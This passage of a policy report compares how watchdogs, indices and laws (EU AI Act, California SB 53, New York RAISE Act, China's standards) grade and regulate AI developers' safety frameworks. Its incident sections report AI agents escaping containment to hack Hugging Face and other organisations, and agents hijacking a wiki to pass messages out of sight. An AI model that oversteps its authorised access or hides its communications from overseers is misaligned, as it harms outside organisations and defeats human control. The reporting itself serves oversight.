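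The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published a tracker that rated each of the original sixteen companies. Most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. This strict test groups very different companies together. xAI had published a draft framework nine days earlier, while Mistral still had none when SaferAI scored the published frameworks later that year. The Midas Project also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

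### Three editions of the transparency index

The Stanford index scores what companies disclose, whether or not they promised to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

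"Companies score worse this year" is the first finding listed on the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the index covers. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
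| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

The average for these nine companies fell only six points, from 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. The rest of the overall drop came from replacing five companies that had averaged about 63 with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) that averaged 21.5.

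Even the six points are not a clean measure, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Better evidence of a decline is that companies have stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Meta listed the behaviours it restricted in Llama 2 but published no similar list for Llama 4.

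Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that Stanford contacted prepared their own reports for the index, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. Companies that prepared reports scored about twice as high as the rest, the same pattern as in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Wan and colleagues made a rough attempt to explain this by looking at six indicators that depend on something public, such as a change log, which the Stanford team could find without the company's help. On these, companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The cooperative companies seem more open in general, but the gap is smaller than in the overall scores, which suggests that taking part also raises a score.

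### Openness and safety

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, by disclosing details that almost no other company publishes, such as the water it used for training and the $10 million it spent on its Granite model. These facts are useful to researchers and customers, but they don't show whether a model is dangerous. Only about a quarter of the indicators concern risks, safeguards, monitoring after release or accountability, so a company could fail all of these and still score about 75. A company that publishes a risk evaluation gets credit for it even if the result is alarming.

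The two goals can also conflict. A company earns a point for releasing its model's weights, but the Future of Life Institute has urged Meta to be more cautious about doing so. Google told the Stanford team that details about its computing power could help attackers reverse-engineer its models, though it also cited trade secrets. Wan and colleagues accept that there are trade-offs but think companies can say more about security with little downside. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their weights.

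Disclosure is still necessary for most other kinds of grading. Outsiders can't check a test they don't know about, and they can't tell whether a developer has weakened its framework if the old version is gone.

### How the promises to pause changed

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Readers can use the comparison to check the Future of Life Institute panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

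Anthropic changed its promises the most. In 2023 it promised to pause scaling or "delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu could not find this change in Anthropic's own account of the revision. Version 2.2 still had a firm rule for models that needed stronger protection against theft: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard." Version 3.0, published in February 2026, requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of all its competitors, and only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

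OpenAI still promises to halt development at its Critical level, but version 2 of its framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI included this in its list of changes, but did not mention that it had dropped the earlier version's promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 has only an optional clause on outside testing.

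Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind's safety framework has let the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The company had also said that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated through red-teaming" (simulated attacks), but it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary." It said it had "sharpened" its capability thresholds, but it had removed the only number from the threshold for AI research.

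Meta used to say that if a model reached its High risk level, "we will not release the frontier AI externally." The new rule is "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta discloses the change in its change log. This is less of a retreat than it sounds, because Meta must have strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate, and because OpenAI already releases models at its own High level with safeguards.

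So the panel's finding covers changes of very different sizes. Of the changes described here, only Anthropic's removed a firm rule to stop training.

Zhu also counted the changes in twelve revisions by seven developers and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's latest revision. With those included, weakened or removed commitments make up 48% of all changes. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks got better or worse, because a new duty to write a report counts as much as a removed promise to pause.

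In their own accounts of what had changed, companies did not fully identify 64% of the changes, including 30% that they left out altogether. They fully identified a smaller share of weakenings than of strengthenings (30% against 48%), but omitted the two about equally often (33% and 30%). This suggests that companies often mention the subject of a weakened promise without clearly saying that the promise is weaker. However, the coding is least reliable in distinguishing full from partial mentions. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and checked it himself, and no second person coded the texts independently.

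### Critics and companies on the retreat

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described a "moving goalpost" that has "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't keep. On this view, developers changed their rules once the rules began to constrain them.

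The timing supports the critics, because a promise to stop at a danger point is worth little if the developer can withdraw it before reaching that point. In the announcement that Zhu quotes, Anthropic says of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that it chose to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels", and it presents this as honesty.

The companies give three kinds of reasons. One is competition, since a developer that pauses alone may lose its lead without making the world safer. Another is experience; Anthropic (2026) writes that more than two years with its policy taught it "a great deal about its benefits and its shortcomings." The third is that some early thresholds were unworkable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with better training methods) or after six months of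 other improvements. Version 3.0 instead requires a risk report every three to six months.

Experience and unworkable thresholds are good reasons for a change like that one, because a multiple of computing power is a crude sign of danger. But only competition explains why Anthropic's duty to delay should end when it loses its lead.

If competition is the obstacle, developers should welcome a pause that applies to everyone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that every such call depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. The proposals also do not specify what would start or end a pause. These statements fit the companies' explanation, but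 they are weak evidence for it, because a company that supports a joint pause does not have to change anything until its competitors agree.

### Did the indices improve conduct?

The clearest effects of an index are on disclosure. In 2024, companies wrote reports for Stanford's index that disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. They probably would not have published these reports without the index. In 2025, their responses to the initial scores helped raise the average score by almost ten points. Wan and colleagues also say the index led some companies to describe for the first time how they secure their model weights. However, OpenAI and AI21 Labs withdrew information they had disclosed, which shows that such gains can disappear within a year.

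Participation is a weaker sign, because a company may choose the index that asks for less or gets more attention. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that companies had little or no interest in its survey at first, and five now answer it. Over roughly the same period, the number of companies preparing reports for Stanford fell by half. Anthropic and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but neither prepared a report on Stanford's 100 indicators.

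Frameworks have become more complete, but the institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Google DeepMind, for example, added harmful manipulation to its framework after the EU's Code of Practice named it a systemic risk. Meta made 57 new commitments in 2026, after California's law took effect.

The institute also credits OpenAI with strong and varied outside testing. This testing improved after OpenAI had weakened its written promise of outside access, so someone who tracked only the promise would have recorded a decline.

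None of this shows how much the indices contributed, because there is no comparison group. Several indices grade nearly all the most prominent developers at once. The developers they leave out are mostly smaller and under less pressure from journalists, customers and governments, so any difference in their conduct could have causes other than the grading.

Comparing the same developers before and after a grading does not solve the problem either, because so much else changed. The Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. Models became far more capable, and competition gave developers reasons to loosen their rules. An index could have slowed a decline, or it could have had no effect. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before California's law took effect and 72% afterwards, but Zhu draws no conclusion about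 the law's effect because there were so few revisions in either period.

Stanford could better test whether its index leads companies to disclose more by writing 40 new indicators before its next edition, telling the companies about a random 20, and scoring all 40. The same laws and competition would affect both halves, so if companies disclosed more on the 20 they knew about, the index would be the likely cause. The same method could work for inexpensive practices, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, but not for a pause in training, because no developer would pause to gain one point.

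## What governments require and what regulators can see

Governments can order AI developers to hand over evidence that outside graders can only request. The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break them. California's narrower law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. China regulates AI services offered to the public, mainly for the content they produce.

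The European and American laws leave each developer to choose its own risk limits and write them into a safety framework, and they penalise developers that ignore their own frameworks. The laws themselves set no maximum level of risk.

### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every such developer must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

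Developers of the most capable models have further duties because the Act treats those models as posing a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* adds that the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that used less. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

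The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in some of this with ten safety and security commitments for developers that sign it. Under its terms, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the Act.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the big Chinese developers are not on the list. They have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information.

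A signatory first writes a safety framework, which it must finish at least two weeks before releasing the model. For each main kind of risk, the framework defines tiers of dangerous ability, much like the capability thresholds developers already use. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do. The signatory also describes the safeguards for each tier and forecasts when its models will reach the next tier.

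Before release, the signatory identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may develop, sell or use the model only once it has found the risks acceptable. This rule is firmer than the promises to pause in most frameworks because it makes no exception for a developer whose competitors press ahead, although the signatory itself decides what counts as acceptable.

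Norvane, the invented developer, accepted a 1% yearly chance of enabling a major cyberattack. Under the Code it could accept 10%. It could also call the risk "moderate" without giving a number, because the Code allows qualitative estimates. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could reply that Norvane's justification is inadequate, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it to cite.

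The Code is stricter about methods. Evaluations have to be at least state of the art, and the developer needs a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation. Norvane's four-day test without tools would probably not meet these requirements. Safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which a developer can show by following best practice. The Code defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as best, so the standard for safeguards is partly relative to what other developers do.

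It also makes quiet changes to a framework harder. A signatory must review its framework at least once a year, record any time it did not follow the framework, and explain how and why it made each update. Zhu found that developers' accounts of past revisions often fell short of this.

### What goes to the AI Office and what is published

The AI Office sees far more than the public does:

| Evidence | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
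|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text within five business days of approval, and every update | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full text by the day of release, usually updated every six months for the most capable models | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Test records | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks | Nothing required |
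| Serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then updates and a final report | Nothing required |
| Detailed design of the model | On request, for at least ten years after release | Nothing required |

A developer may redact the model report only where national security law requires it, and the AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days for the full text. The report covers much of the information missing from the system cards discussed earlier. It must explain how testers brought out the model's abilities, what access and resources they had, how the scores compare with human baselines, and under what conditions the argument for safety would no longer hold. An official who read Norvane's report should be able to see how limited its testing was. Officials can also use the random samples to check whether a model failed a task or refused it.

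The public summaries are much weaker evidence. A signatory can leave out sensitive commercial information and has to publish only what is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it, but outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has given one to the AI Office.

One rule could make more evidence public. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and any reasoning the models write out. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A developer doesn't have to provide this access for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe.

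### Powers to inspect and punish

The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only talk to developers informally. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office prefers to begin with talks, called technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes as "a first tool of choice". If the talks are not enough, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can examine the model under Article 92. It can order a developer under Article 93 to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer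 can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets detailed rules on inspection, came into force on 10 August 2026. It lets officials demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, and change the state of the system while they use it. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the officials tested, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the next inspection. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Otherwise, a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

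The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act applies the same 3% limit to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum for those failures, 1% or €7.5 million.

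### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information." Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

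Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Some developers received no safety request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

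Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number for requests covering safety, security and copyright together, which makes the safety inquiry look broader than Virkkunen described.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. None of these reports mentions a fine, an inspection of a model or a corrective order. The companies' answers are not public.

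The AI Office has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the whole office. The two figures may cover slightly different groups, but both are small compared with the 160 staff that a report cited by Christoph recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

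Outside experts give regulators some extra capacity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent members and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The whistleblower channel may matter more than a few extra officials, since someone inside the company knows which documents to ask for.

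A fine could take years even if the AI Office finds a serious breach. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which took effect for the biggest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but did not fine the company until December 2025. In that time, an AI developer might replace its flagship model several times. The power to restrict a model is therefore more useful against an immediate danger than the power to fine.

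### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks.

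The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines which risks a developer's framework must address, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers, security for model weights and internal governance, but the developer decides what those should be.

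Once the developer has published the framework, however, it can be fined for breaking it or for misleading the public about whether it complies. State officials also receive summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they matter because a company may run its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

Vague wording makes a safety framework harder to enforce, as an early dispute over SB 53 shows. In February 2026, Fortune reported that The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul commitments, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber risk, and the watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that it required these safeguards only if the model could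 also work autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the text was ambiguous. A regulator would have to show that its own reading of the framework was right before it could punish OpenAI.

New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. The main terms compare as follows:

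| | EU | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | $10^{25}$ operations, with exceptions | $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{26}$ operations |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
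| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, penalties August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American penalties are too small to deter the largest companies by themselves. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just over California's revenue threshold, and about 0.0003% for Alphabet. The bad publicity and the legal record of a violation would probably hurt a large company more than the fine.

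Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315. Each new state law increases the pressure for one national rule, which could be stricter or weaker. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts. A September 2026 Senate bill described by Mills would create a federal safety board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so the penalty for one uncorrected violation could reach California's maximum in four days.

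### Why the computing threshold matters

Regulators count computing operations because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. The total only roughly indicates how capable the model will be, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with fewer operations.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold. If Kaplan's figures also include that training, some of the most capable models in the world are not frontier models under California law.

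Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under SB 53, because Kaplan wrote only that "most" of its models fall below the threshold, and one model above it is enough to qualify. Anthropic would then have to publish a framework. But it would have to publish a report with each release only for models above the threshold, so it could legally release a smaller but more capable model without one. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover many of the models that fall below SB 53's.

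Even the lower limit will not work forever. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor $a$ each year. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today could then be matched with $10^{25}$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln a}$$

years. If $a$ is 3, this takes 2.1 years, and if $a$ is 6, only 1.3. By then, developers could build a model as dangerous as today's largest without crossing the EU's line.

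In the EU, the Commission can designate a model on other grounds or change the threshold itself, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. A developer can also argue that its model is harmless despite its size. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. A law could avoid much of the problem by also covering any model that matches the best existing ones on agreed tests, although regulators would need to trust those tests.

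### China's rules

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Like the AI Act, the Measures leave out much research and development, because they do not apply to a company that builds a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

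China's rules set the kind of numerical limits that Europe and the United States lack. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, describes how to test a service before registration. Testers ask at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit, like the harmless requests in the Artificial Analysis index, discourages developers from passing by having the model refuse everything.

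The document later became a national standard, GB/T 45654. The T marks it as recommended, but a company that wants to register has good reason to follow it. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. A 90% pass rate may be reasonable for these, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a biological weapon. The tests also do not measure whether a model can help an expert build such a weapon, or whether it can escape its developer's control.

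Since September 2025, another set of binding rules in China has required labels on AI-generated content. China has also required network operators since November 2025 to report relatively serious cyber incidents within four hours, whether or not they involve AI, compared with five days for a serious breach under the EU's Code.

China addresses severe risks mainly in voluntary texts. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends safeguards but sets no penalties. A Chinese developer can therefore meet strict binding rules without setting any capability thresholds, which helps explain why registration in China gets it limited credit abroad.

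### What technical standards certify

A company can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, runs internal audits and corrects problems. The company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and what level of risk it accepts. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has an orderly process, but it does not show that a Claude model is safe or that the company's risk thresholds are low enough.

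The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is a voluntary guide that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It offers no certification. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

European harmonised standards, which the EU asks its recognised standards bodies to write, have more legal weight. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Article 55 of the AI Act applies this presumption to models with systemic risk. Until a suitable standard exists, developers of these models can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

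Most of the current work on these standards concerns high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, and that work is late. According to the European Commission, the EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. A standard for frontier models would be harder to write, because its drafters would have to agree on which tests show that a model is safe enough, and developers don't yet agree on that.

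Other laws can also give standards legal effect. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework takes national and international standards into account, so a company that promises to follow ISO/IEC 42001 can be held to that promise in California. A company could also meet the requirement by explaining why it follows no standards.

### Incident reporting and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not notice for days, according to a summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

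The Code of Practice gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI first learned this on 21 July, it had until 26 July, almost two weeks after the attack ended. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has a later deadline than one that spots the problem at once.

It is also unclear whether the duty applied. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, since the model was unreleased and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This would leave a serious gap, because developers test dangerous abilities before release, often with weaker safeguards.

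There are good arguments on the other side. Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers to reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. OpenAI has signed the Code, which covers incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, including before release. Stan reports that one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the European market, the exemption for unreleased models is a weaker defence. Article 2(8) also excludes real-world testing from the exemption, but the Act uses that term for planned trials, so it may not cover an escape.

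OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to an earlier report linked by Euractiv. That leaves the legal question open, since a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to. The EU's investigation may settle the question. It also covers an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

California's rules would probably have covered less. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control over a model causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether each of these conditions was met. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was not yet in force.

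An incident without measurable damage is even easier to miss. OpenAI agents took over an abandoned German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the activity, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI later filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. The Code tells developers to consider near misses when they reassess a model, but gives no deadline for reporting one that caused no serious harm.

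Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and AI regulators could do the same. They could require developers to file a short notice whenever a model gets out of its test environment, even if the model is unreleased and the escape harms no one. Developers would then not have to decide whether an escape was serious before reporting it. Regulators would still need a way to find incidents that developers miss, such as inspecting developers' logs or taking reports from affected organisations.

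### Enforcement through older law

American authorities can investigate AI developers under existing law. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

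The FTC is using its long-standing authority over unfair and deceptive practices, which does not depend on how much computing was used to train a model. A company that tells customers it tests every model for weeks, when it tests for four days, may be deceiving them whether or not SB 53 applies. The agency can compel companies to hand over evidence that no index can get. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it gets an order to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

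California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A court can consider that claim without first deciding whether the attack counts as an incident under SB 53 or what OpenAI's framework promised.

The two approaches give developers different incentives. Deception law makes it risky for a company to promise more than it delivers, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. A claim based on foreseeable harm depends on what the company should have done. If California wins on that ground, a vague framework will be less useful as a defence.

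## How the scales compare with one another and with the law

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, and SaferAI gives the framework 34%, which would be an F in most American schools. The European Commission and California can penalise Anthropic for falling short of its legal duties, but they do not grade the framework. These results may conflict or may measure different aspects of the same company.

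### Why ratings of the same company differ

Investors have the same problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as emissions and labour practices. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

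The agencies disagreed because they differed in what they counted (scope), how they judged it (measurement) and how much each item contributed to the total (weight). One agency might include lobbying while another leaves it out, and two agencies might both rate labour practices, one by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases. To separate the three effects, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, calculated each agency's score for a firm in each category, and inferred the agency's weights by regression. Measurement caused 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%.

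Suppose two graders score Norvane, the invented developer. Grader A gives its framework 80 and its risk assessment 30, and counts each for half, for a total of 55. Grader B leaves out the framework but includes the safeguards, which get 20. B takes Norvane's system card at face value, so the risk assessment gets 50, and counts for three quarters of B's total of 42.5. The framework adds 40 points to A's total and the safeguards add 5 to B's, so the gap between the totals is

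$$55-42.5=\underbrace{(40-5)}_{\text{scope}}+\underbrace{0.5\,(30-50)}_{\text{measurement}}+\underbrace{50\,(0.5-0.75)}_{\text{weight}}=35-10-12.5$$

The graders disagree about nearly everything, but their totals differ by only 12.5 points because the disagreements partly cancel out. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that two graders agree about a company.

Weights are the easiest thing to harmonise, but Berg and colleagues point out that harmonising them would remove little of the disagreement between ESG ratings. If AI gradings behave the same way, agreeing on weights for a common scale would leave most of the disagreement in place. The split between scope and measurement is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how the researchers categorised indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had none in common, and all the disagreement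 would have counted as scope. But a different, published set of categories gave similar results.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. An agency that scored a firm well in one category tended to score it well in the others, and this tendency explained 15% of the variation in category scores. FLI's results are consistent with such an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains, from benchmark scores to whistleblowing. They may be better in every domain, but reviewers who already think well of a company may also read ambiguous evidence in its favour. FLI could test for this by asking a few reviewers to grade frameworks with the companies' names removed.

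Credit agencies agree so closely partly because they all predict the same event, a default. Berg (2025), in a later article also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because they have no single measurable outcome. Grades for AI developers also lack such an outcome. Berg favours standard disclosures by companies but warns that regulating how agencies interpret them may hinder innovation. His argument, applied to AI, supports common reporting formats such as STREAM more than an official grade.

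### FLI and SaferAI on the same frameworks

Both organisations have graded the safety frameworks of five developers:

| Developer | FLI grade | FLI rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 1 | 34% | 1 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 3 | 20% | 4 |
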